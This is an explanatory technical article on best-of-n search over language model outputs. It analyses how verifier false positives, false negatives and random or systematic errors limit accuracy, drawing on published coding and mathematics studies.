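# Verifier error and bias in best-of-n search over model outputs

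## How best-of-n search uses an automated check

Best-of-n search is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without retraining it. A program gives the model the same request n times, runs an automated check on each output, and submits the one that does best on the check. Researchers also call this repeated sampling or resampling, and class it as test-time compute, which is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. It suits programming especially well because a program can easily check code by running it, but people also use it for mathematics, question answering and web research.

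The check makes mistakes. A test suite can pass a broken program, and a model acting as a judge can accept a plausible wrong answer. How much the search helps depends on these mistakes and on how good the model generating the outputs is.

### One task, from prompt to submission

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or zero if the list is empty. The search program sends the same prompt eight times to a model, called the generator. The generator picks each word with some randomness, so it writes eight different programs, called candidates. An agent, which is a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, can also serve as the generator.

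The search program then runs a test suite on every candidate. The suite calls the function on a few ordinary lists and compares the results with the known averages. The suite is the verifier in this example, meaning the automated check that accepts, rejects or scores each candidate.

Suppose three of the eight candidates are correct. Two of them pass, but the suite rejects the third because it misses a time limit while the machine is busy. Of the five wrong candidates, three get ordinary averages wrong and fail. The other two handle ordinary lists but crash on an empty one, and they pass because the suite never tests an empty list.

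| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | True positive (2) | False positive (2) |
| **Verifier rejects** | False negative (1) | True negative (3) |

Four candidates pass the check. The search program picks one of them at random and submits it, with a 50% chance of being right. Without the check, a random pick from all eight would have a three in eight chance, or 37.5%. Accuracy after selection is the probability that the submitted candidate is correct, which is what a user cares about.

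Three rates measure the verifier's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here two of three. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here two of five. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here two of four.

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, which can differ greatly from the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 candidates for a hard task are correct, and a verifier accepts all 10 along with 1% of the rest. It then accepts about 10 wrong programs, so its precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is only about one half. Under a pass-or-fail check, generating more candidates cannot raise accuracy above the verifier's precision.

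*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the true and false positive rates for one fixed question and one fixed generator, so the rates can change with the generator even when the verifier stays the same. In the averaging task, if a different generator made only crude arithmetic mistakes, the same test suite would catch all of them and its false positive rate would be zero. If the generator's only mistake was to forget the empty list, the rate would be 100%, because the suite would miss it every time.

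The example shows both ways a verifier can go wrong. The timeout is a random error, a mistake drawn afresh each time the check runs and independent of the candidate's other properties. A second run on a quieter machine would probably accept the program. The missing empty list is a systematic bias, a mistake that recurs because of a property of the candidate, the task or the check. The suite would pass the same two broken programs on every run.

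### Two rules for choosing

The search above chose at random among the accepted candidates. Iyengar (2026) analyses this rule in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, adding that if the verifier accepts nothing, the search submits nothing and counts as a failure. Taking the first accepted candidate is equivalent to choosing one at random, because the candidates are independent and arrive in no particular order. Dorner and colleagues study rejection sampling, a version with no fixed n that keeps drawing candidates until one passes.

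The other rule needs a verifier that gives each candidate a numerical score. The score might come from a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or from a language model asked how likely the answer is to be correct. The search submits the candidate with the highest score and breaks ties at random. It always submits a candidate, even if all of them are poor. Adding a cut-off turns the score into a pass-or-fail check, so the same verifier can be used with either rule.

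Working systems often combine an automated check with the generator's own probabilities. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) run a set of visible tests on each candidate program and submit the passing program with the highest average log-probability per token, which measures how predictable the program's text was to the generator that wrote it. If no candidate passes, they submit the one with the highest average anyway. They then grade the submission on separate tests that were not used to choose it. Grading with the same tests used for selection would make the search look better than it is.

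### Coverage

No rule can choose a correct candidate that the generator never produced. Coverage is the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct, and programmers also know it as pass@n. If each candidate has probability p of being correct, independently of the others, then all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 10%, one candidate gives 10% coverage, ten give 65%, and fifty give more than 99%.

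The p in this formula applies to a single task, and substituting an average over many tasks gives coverage estimates that are far too high. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample, and extra tries rarely help on those. If half the tasks were impossible and the model solved the other half 54% of the time, the average would still be 27%, but coverage would never exceed 50%.

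The standard way to estimate coverage without knowing p is to draw a pool of N candidates for a task, count the c correct ones, and compute the fraction of all possible groups of n from the pool that contain no correct candidate. The estimate is one minus that fraction, or 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The pool of eight averaging programs contains 28 possible pairs, of which 10 have no correct member, so the estimate for n = 2 is 18/28, or 64%. Using the observed 3/8 as p in the simple formula gives 61%, and this shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

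*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) used this estimator to measure coverage with up to 10,000 candidates per problem. Coverage kept rising with more candidates on nearly every combination of model and task. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one candidate to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real bugs in open-source projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Extra attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

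The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect had seen less code in training, solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 tries. Where coverage did rise, it often rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase in candidates added a similar amount. This is much slower than the formula gives for any one task. Later work, which Iyengar follows, attributes the difference to the spread of difficulty across tasks, with the easy ones solved early and a long tail of hard ones solved a few at a time.

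### Proof checkers, tests and judges

In the SWE-bench figures, an issue counts as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own grading tests. Someone fixing a new bug has no such tests for choosing among attempts. For accuracy after selection to match this coverage, the verifier has to accept at least one correct candidate whenever one exists and reject every incorrect one.

A sound proof checker meets the second condition by design, because it accepts only valid proofs. The best-known example is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If a generator writes 10,000 attempted proofs and one of them is valid, the checker will accept it and reject the other 9,999. The guarantee covers the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem the writer had in mind.

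An automated check also depends on the checker's code being free of bugs. Lean checks proofs with a small trusted program called the kernel, and a June presentation from Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels written in different programming languages. Disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch alone. On 28 July 2026, Lean released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the reference kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. One of the independent kernels did not have this bug, though it had recently had an unrelated one.

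Tests offer no comparable guarantee. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs and can miss a failure on others, such as the empty list. Judges and reward models may not run the program at all. Papers are not always consistent about how reliable tests are. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) first counts code with a test suite among the few domains that have a perfect verifier, then in the next sentence lists a finite test suite among the proxies that a wrong answer can pass. The second description is accurate. Brown and colleagues likewise group unit tests with proof checkers when they report that coverage turns directly into performance, but later discuss errors they found in the tests.

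### Selection falls behind coverage

The gap between coverage and accuracy in the *Large Language Monkeys* data is widest in mathematics, where no test suite was available to select answers. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 answers per problem and 98.44% (126 of the 128 problems) with 10,000.

Three methods were used to pick out the correct answers: majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 candidates. Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, reanalysing the same published samples, puts majority voting near 43%, or about 55 problems. On about 70 problems, then, the candidates included a correct answer, but majority voting selected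 a wrong one.

A majority vote is also a verifier, because it scores each candidate by how many others reached the same final answer. Suppose the correct answer appears in 1% of candidates and one particular wrong answer in 5%. A vote over ten candidates could pick either one, but ten thousand candidates will contain about 100 correct answers and 500 copies of the wrong one, so the vote will almost certainly fail. *When More Sampling Hurts* describes separate ceilings for coverage and voting. Coverage is limited by what the model could ever produce, while voting can succeed only where the model's most common answer is correct.

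Brown and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses inflate the coverage figure, since 10,000 guesses at a number will sometimes include the right one by chance. They read 105 worked solutions with correct final answers and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. Those solutions came from GSM8K, a set of school problems easier than those in MATH, so luck may play a larger part on MATH. Still, the result suggests that correct answers usually come with correct reasoning, which a better verifier could recognise.

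This 2024 result comes from models that are now far behind the leaders, so the 43% figure doesn't measure how well current models do mathematics. Developers still select among samples, though. In 2025 Anthropic gave two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The model scored 77.2% without the extra computation. To reach 82.0%, Anthropic sampled several patches in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and had an internal scoring model choose from the rest. Similarly, when several agents have worked on the same problem, the coding tool Cursor evaluates all the runs and recommends one to the customer.

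*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports results for an open NVIDIA model that judges its own attempts. The model compares attempts in pairs, in both orders, and grades each on a 20-step scale against three criteria, such as whether any errors remain unresolved. A short tournament then picks the winner. With five attempts per task, accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 62.7% to 71.9%. With three attempts per question, accuracy on 400 web-research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark rose from 71.5% to 79.8%, about 70% of the gain that perfect selection would have given. That puts coverage at roughly 83%, so the verifier's bad choices still lowered accuracy by three or four points. This loss is far smaller than in the 2024 data, but choosing among only three candidates also leaves much less room for loss.

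On three versions of SWE-bench, the same method gained only 1.1 to 2.4 points. Such a small gain can mean that the extra attempts contained few new correct patches, or that the verifier failed to identify them. Galanti and colleagues distinguish three types of failure in code. In generation failure, no candidate is correct. In test-discrimination failure, a correct candidate exists, but the tests don't distinguish it from the wrong ones. In aggregation failure, the tests provide the necessary information, but the selection rule misuses it, for instance by giving unreliable tests full weight. Drawing more candidates can fix a generation failure, but it doesn't improve the tests.

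## Why false positives cap accuracy under a pass-or-fail check

Drawing more candidates does not change the verifier, so the verifier's mistakes limit how high accuracy after selection can rise. For a single task, the limit depends on the solve rate p (the probability that one candidate is correct) and the verifier's true positive rate t and false positive rate f.

### The success formula

A new candidate is correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). In all other cases the verifier rejects it. The probability that the verifier accepts a candidate, right or wrong, is therefore

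s = a + f(1 − p).

Suppose the search program submits the first candidate that passes. To submit a correct answer on the third draw, for example, the verifier must reject two candidates, with probability (1 − s)², and then accept a correct one, with probability a. Adding up these chances for every draw from the first to the nth gives accuracy after selection, written S_n:

S_n = a + (1 − s)a + (1 − s)²a + … + (1 − s)^(n−1) a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

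The factor 1 − (1 − s)^n is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the n candidates, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The factor a/s is the verifier's precision, which does not depend on n. Extra candidates therefore make a submission more likely without making it more likely to be correct. S_n rises towards a/s but never exceeds it, which is why a/s is called the precision ceiling. Once one candidate has passed, drawing more for the same task does not improve accuracy.

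Iyengar proves the same formula for a random choice among accepted candidates. The proof assumes that, for a given task, the candidates are independent and p, t and f stay the same from draw to draw. The verdicts need not be random. A test suite that always passes the same broken program still has a definite f, because the generator's programs vary randomly. The assumption fails when an agent can see its earlier attempts, since it may repeat or avoid their mistakes. Iyengar also warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers may bias the predictions, especially at large n.

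### What each kind of error costs

Take a task that the generator solves 20% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.18, s is 0.22 and the ceiling is 0.82. The table compares this verifier with a version that accepts half as many wrong candidates and another that rejects half as many correct ones.

| Candidates drawn | Coverage | t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | False positives halved (f = 0.025) | False negatives halved (t = 0.95) |
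|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

With five candidates, halving the false positives raises accuracy about as much as halving the false negatives. With twenty, halving the false positives adds eight points, compared with one point for halving the false negatives.

Writing the ceiling as odds shows why. Among accepted candidates, the odds of being correct are

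(p / (1 − p)) × (t / f).

The first term is the odds that a candidate is correct before the check, here 1 to 4. The verifier multiplies these odds by t/f, here 18, which gives 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance that an accepted candidate is correct. Halving f doubles the multiplier to 36. Raising t to its maximum of 1, so that the verifier accepts every correct candidate, would only raise the multiplier from 18 to 20.

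If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 1 and false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. With p at 0.2 and t at 0.9, the search needs 16 candidates to reach 95% accuracy. If t drops to 0.45, it needs 32. When the verifier also accepts wrong candidates, false negatives lower the ceiling too. With f at 0.05, the same drop in t lowers the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.69.

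False negatives matter relatively more when n is small. With one candidate, accuracy is tp, which is never better than submitting the candidate unchecked. Iyengar describes a search on SWE-bench Verified in which a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct, and any patch below 0.5 was discarded. With a single attempt per issue, this filter cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded correct patches and had nothing to replace them with. False positives do little harm until the search has drawn enough candidates to include some. If the verifier in the table accepted no wrong candidates, accuracy would rise from 0.58 to 0.63 with five candidates and from 0.81 to 0.98 with twenty.

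Extra samples can't make up for false negatives if the verifier rejects every kind of correct answer the generator writes. For example, a test might require an average rounded to two decimal places when the prompt never mentions rounding. Then t is zero for that task, accuracy is zero at any n, and any program that passes is wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, mention this possibility and say it is unclear whether it arises in practice. Something very similar happened with the tests they used for grading. On 28 programming tasks, those tests failed every program that had passed an easier suite, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug in how the grading code compared large numbers.

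### Hard tasks have low ceilings

If the same verifier, with t at 0.9 and f at 0.05, checks answers to a task that the generator solves only 2% of the time, the odds that a candidate is correct are 1 to 49 before the check. Passing the check multiplies those odds by t/f, or 18, which caps accuracy at 0.27. With 200 candidates, coverage is 98%, but nearly three in four submissions are wrong. Raising the cap to 0.90 would require a false positive rate of about 0.2%, so a verifier that works well on easy tasks may pass mostly wrong answers on hard ones.

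This calculation holds t and f fixed as the task gets harder, which may overstate the verifier's accuracy on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On harder problems, the judges recognised a smaller share of the correct answers, while the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. When t falls on hard problems, the ceiling on accuracy falls further.

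Human graders have found the same pattern in accepted mathematics solutions. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study best-of-n as a way to collect training examples, and their formula for precision is the one above with t set to 1. They drew up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B, an open model, and accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a pass. Three people with mathematics doctorates graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from. The graders judged 28% of the solutions wrong for problems that took one or two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight.

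With samples of this size, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. Only one person graded each solution, so we don't know how far graders would have agreed. The verifier compared final answers, so many of the solutions counted as wrong reached the expected answer through faulty reasoning. That matters when the reasoning will be used to train another model, but much less to someone who only needs the answer. The proportions are well above the under 10% that Brown and colleagues found on easier school problems.

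False positives kept accuracy low in automated program repair before language models wrote much code. A typical repair system tries many small edits to a buggy program and keeps one that passes the tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) examined 1,104 sets of possible edits. Typically, a set held at most one correct patch for a bug, and wrong patches that passed every test were orders of magnitude more common. With a hundred such patches for every correct one, a random choice among the passing patches would be right about 1% of the time. Larger sets contained correct patches for more bugs, but a system could find fewer of them, because testing took longer and the additional wrong patches that passed kept the system from reaching the correct one.

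A benchmark's ceiling is the average of the ceilings on its tasks. If half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.2 and half have 0.02, the two ceilings average 0.54. As with coverage, calculating the ceiling from the average solve rate (0.11) gives a figure that is far too high (0.69). False positive rates also vary between tasks. When Iyengar ran programs for CodeContests against the public tests, the rate was zero on most tasks and high on a few. Accuracy on a task with a zero rate can reach 100% if the generator ever produces a correct solution that the tests accept, so the loss comes from the weakly tested tasks.

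### Weak models against one GPT-4o sample

The ceiling also limits how far a cheap model can catch up with a better one by making more attempts. The coverage results of 2024 had raised hopes that it could catch up completely. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, using the tests that came with each benchmark as the verifier. They then ran the programs that passed against the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which served as the reference check, a stronger check treated as the truth.

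The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B, CodeGen and Code Llama 7B, through Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command family, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study used 200 samples per model and task for HumanEval (1,000 for the weak model Command Light) and at least 50 for MBPP. It excluded tasks with faulty grading code and tasks where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. On the remaining 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks, the verifier rejected no correct program, so t is 1 in the notation above.

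For each model, Stroebl and colleagues estimated the accuracy of a single unchecked sample and the precision ceiling, which is the share of passing programs that were correct. If a strong model is right 85% of the time with one sample and a weak model's ceiling is 80%, the weak model cannot match that accuracy, however many samples it draws. Many of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Ceilings rose with single-sample accuracy in a nearly straight line, across models from several companies.

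Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on those tasks. The false positives often had ordinary bugs. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen's program also converted each number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. For every model examined, false positives also broke instructions about naming, line length and comments more often than correct programs did.

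Some details of the study count against the weak models and others favour them. The extended tests can be too strict when a task is ambiguous. They failed one program for raising an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list, although the authors say such tasks are often unclear about edge cases. The authors expected ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike but did not check. Some models also never produced a passing program on some tasks, so their precision on those tasks could not be measured. Command Light had a substantial number of such tasks, even with 1,000 samples for each. These are probably its hardest tasks, with the lowest accuracy ceilings, so leaving them out makes this weak model look better than it is.

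ICLR published a version of this work in 2026 as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, but the experiments date from 2024. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so the list of models that could or could not match it has little practical use. The comparison behind the list still applies because it is arithmetic. A weaker model with many attempts cannot beat a single attempt by a stronger model whose accuracy exceeds the weaker model's ceiling.

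### When a wrong program costs something

S_n never falls as n grows, so it never counts another attempt as harmful. But it treats a wrong submission and no submission as equally bad, and a hidden bug can do much more harm than an unfinished task. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct submission a reward of 1, no submission a reward of 0, and a wrong submission a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Using 200 samples for each HumanEval task, they submitted the first program that passed within a given number of attempts and averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the samples.

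With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. These numbers ignore the computation each attempt requires, and accounting for it would lower them further. The curves for GPT-4o were almost flat because its first attempt solved most of the tasks it could solve at all.

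The formula alone does not produce a finite optimum. If a wrong submission carries a penalty of c, each further draw on a single task has an expected value proportional to a − c·f(1 − p). This is positive whenever precision is above c/(1 + c), and its sign is the same on every draw. With a penalty of 4, precision has to be above 80%. The task with a ceiling of 0.82 is just above that, so its search should continue until something passes, while the search on the task with a ceiling of 0.27 should never start.

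The best number of attempts is finite when the search program has no information about whether a task is easy or hard. Stroebl and colleagues found that HumanEval tasks fell mostly into two groups, those a model nearly always solved and those it rarely did. They built a simple model of this split, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The table shows results for a search that stops once the verifier accepts a program.

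| Attempt | Chance the task is hard | Chance a correct program passes | Chance a wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on a hard task most passing programs are wrong. With a penalty of 1, only the first two attempts are worth making, and with a penalty of 4, only the first is. With a penalty of 10, even the first attempt loses on average, and the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models in Stroebl and colleagues' calculation.

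How quickly the risk grows depends on the generator. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose gradually, so at low penalties the best number of attempts was much higher. The authors could not explain the difference. They also had no evidence about which penalty fits any real use of the models, so the finding that the optimum can be small carries over to other settings, but the figure of five does not. Choosing n in practice requires estimates of p, t and f for the tasks at hand.

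### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share falls as generators improve, while f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises.

Iyengar measured f in 2026 using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. On HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by single-sample accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by f, with a rank correlation of 0.97. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models. Iyengar calls this a replication, but it measures a different quantity on the same HumanEval and MBPP programs. The new evidence comes from CodeContests, where Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against the public tests and then the full ones, and found that three generators ranked in the same order by accuracy and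 by f.

Both trends can hold at once because a stronger generator writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose two generators each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate p | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate f | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Correct programs, all accepted | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 40 | 30 |
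| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 16.7% | 3.2% |

The tests are six times as likely to pass a wrong program from the stronger generator as one from the weaker generator. But the stronger generator's odds of writing a correct program are 36 times as high, so its accuracy ceiling is higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.83.

A better generator doesn't always have a higher ceiling. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while f rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the odds of a correct program grow by a factor of 2.25 but f triples, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 2.4% to 3.2%. The HumanEval and MBPP results show no general trend of this kind, but a developer who switches to a better model and keeps the old tests can't assume the tests are as reliable as before.

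Wrong programs from stronger generators probably pass tests more often because the remaining mistakes are subtler, like the forgotten empty list in the averaging task. The mix of tasks may also contribute, since a strong generator writes wrong programs for relatively few tasks, and those may be the ones with weak or ambiguous tests.

Zhou and colleagues, who used language models as judges, could largely rule out the second explanation because they compared generators only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A separate model that checked for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, found fewer in the work of stronger generators. The wrong solutions from these generators tended to carry one early mistake consistently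 through to the end.

Verification can close much of the accuracy gap between a weaker and a stronger model when both use it, because the weaker model's mistakes are easier to catch. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B without a verifier, but only 2.5 points less accurate when GPT-4o judged both models' answers. This is compatible with the 2024 coding result, in which the weak models' accuracy ceilings were below the accuracy of a much stronger model that used no verifier.

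For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar found that adjusting the cut-off for each generator eliminated the rise in false positives, but a fixed test suite has no cut-off to adjust.

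## How random error and systematic bias differ

The success formula includes the verifier's error rates but not the causes of the errors. If a judge that errs at random and a test suite with a missing case accept the same share of wrong programs, they lower the precision ceiling by the same amount. The cause matters when the search program repeats the check, when the errors are concentrated in a few tasks, or when a developer uses the check to train a model.

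### Three kinds of error

Random error, such as the timeout in the averaging task, is also called fresh error. A language model acting as a judge also makes fresh errors if it picks its words with some randomness, because it can accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next.

A candidate-level error is a wrong verdict that the verifier repeats every time it checks a particular candidate, though no visible property links that candidate to the others the verifier gets wrong. For example, a judge run with its randomness switched off may misread a solution the same way every time because of an odd turn of phrase, yet judge a reworded copy correctly.

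A shared error affects a whole class of candidates, or every candidate for a task. The missing empty-list test in the averaging task caused one such error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks in model training, describes another. An answer checker accepted any number that was off by one, but only when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

Candidate-level and shared errors are both systematic biases because both recur. Whether an error is candidate-level or shared depends partly on the generator. An error tied to the exact text affects a single candidate if the generator writes a long solution in new words each time, but it affects every candidate with the same letter if the generator answers a multiple-choice question with one letter.

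Real checks make a mixture of these errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a rule-based answer checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means that failures on the same question are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. Part of the correlation may come from the question's difficulty, which the eight answers also shared.

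### Running the check again

If a task has a solve rate p of 0.2 and the verifier misjudges 10% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, the true positive rate t is 0.9 and the false positive rate f is 0.1. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4, so the ceiling on accuracy is 0.69.

This result is the same for fresh and candidate-level errors, because the search checks each candidate only once. In both cases, the verifier accepts one in ten wrong candidates. Random error can still lead the search to submit a wrong answer, because it averages out only over many measurements and the search accepts a candidate after a single check.

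Now suppose the search runs the check five times on each candidate and follows the majority. If the errors are fresh and independent, a wrong candidate passes only when at least three of the five runs go wrong, which has probability

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0086.

By the same calculation, a correct candidate passes with probability 0.9914. The ratio t/f rises from 9 to about 116, and the ceiling rises from 0.69 to 0.97. If the errors are candidate-level, all five runs return the same verdict and the ceiling stays at 0.69.

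The table adds an intermediate case in which 5% of candidates always get the wrong verdict and fresh errors make up the rest of the 10% error rate.

| Checks per candidate | Ceiling, all errors fresh | Ceiling, half of errors fixed | Ceiling, all errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

In the mixed case, three checks give most of the possible gain and further checks give almost nothing.

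An alternative to majority voting is to accept only candidates that pass twice in a row. If errors are independent between runs, this cuts f to 1% and t to 81%, for a ceiling of 0.95. Only candidates that passed once need a second run, about a quarter of them here, so this takes far fewer runs than checking every candidate five times. It also discards more correct candidates, so the search has to draw more. If the search instead re-runs each failed check until it passes, with up to three runs per candidate, the verifier accepts 27% of wrong candidates and nearly all correct ones, and the ceiling drops to 0.48.

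### Repeated votes from one judge

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how much repeated voting helps LLM judges. They collected 2,458 human-labeled cases in which a judge decides whether a research report, or the record of a coding agent's work, meets one stated requirement, and they treated the human labels as correct. On a fifth of the cases, they ran six judge models nine times each with random sampling and compared majority votes with single votes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and on unsatisfied requirements.

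On the coding cases, taking five votes instead of one added 0.3 to 4.3 points for five of the six models. Going from five votes to nine changed those gains by at most 1.2 points. On the research reports, voting added at most 1.2 points. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, as in the mixed case above.

The sixth model, GPT-OSS-120B, did worse on the coding cases with more votes. With nine votes, it scored 3.6 points lower than with one. On about a fifth of the coding cases, it gave the wrong verdict in most of its nine runs. A single run got those cases right 10.5% of the time, but the majority vote is wrong on all of them by definition. The coding subset had only about 170 cases, so differences of a point or two mean little.

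The result was worse for mathematical proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) collected up to 64 judgments of each complete proof and set the rejection threshold so that the judge wrongly rejected at most 5% of the correct proofs. For one judge model on the Putnam100 problem set, 16 judgments caught 41.4% of the wrong proofs and 64 caught 39.7%. On another set, FirstProof-Eval, the judge caught 35.6% with either 16 or 64 judgments. After 64 judgments, the judge still accepted around 60% of the wrong proofs. This makes t/f roughly 1.5, so passing the check raises the odds that a proof is correct by only about half. The study chose each threshold on the same proofs it used for scoring, so these results may overstate the judge's accuracy.

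### When extra votes lower the ceiling

Iyengar describes all these cases with one number per candidate, q, the probability that a single run of the check accepts that candidate. In the worked example with only fresh errors, q is 0.1 for every wrong candidate. With only candidate-level errors, q is 1 for a tenth of the wrong candidates and 0 for the rest. The average of q over wrong candidates is f in both cases, which is why one check per candidate gives the same ceiling.

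A majority vote over many runs accepts every candidate that a single run would accept with probability above one half, and rejects every candidate with a probability below that. Voting therefore removes a false positive that occurs on a minority of runs, but if the verifier accepts a wrong answer on most runs, the vote will always accept it.

Write T_k and F_k for the true and false positive rates of a majority of k runs, where k is odd. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are (p/(1 − p)) × (T_k/F_k). Compared with a single run, k runs lower the ceiling exactly when

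F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

that is, when voting multiplies the false positives by more than it multiplies the true positives.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are plausible, and each run accepts them with probability 0.75. The other 40% are poor, and each run accepts them with probability 0.05. One run therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over very many runs accepts all the plausible ones and none of the poor ones, or 60%. If every run accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%, voting leaves the true positive rate at 90%. With p at 0.4, voting then lowers the ceiling from 0.56 to 0.50.

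Voting can help even when it raises the false positive rate, as long as it raises the true positive rate by a larger factor. Suppose the wrong answers are the same as before, but each run accepts every correct answer with probability 0.6. Voting then raises the true positive rate from 60% to 100%, a factor of 1.67, and the false positive rate by a factor of only 1.28, so the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53.

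### Eight judges on mathematics and science

Iyengar tested the condition on published data in which eight language models had judged Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question had 100 answers. Each simulated call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the verifier's verdict was the majority verdict of k calls. The table compares nine calls with one.

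| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in false positive rate | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in true positive rate | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling, by question | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling | 0.72, unchanged | 0.57 to 0.64 |
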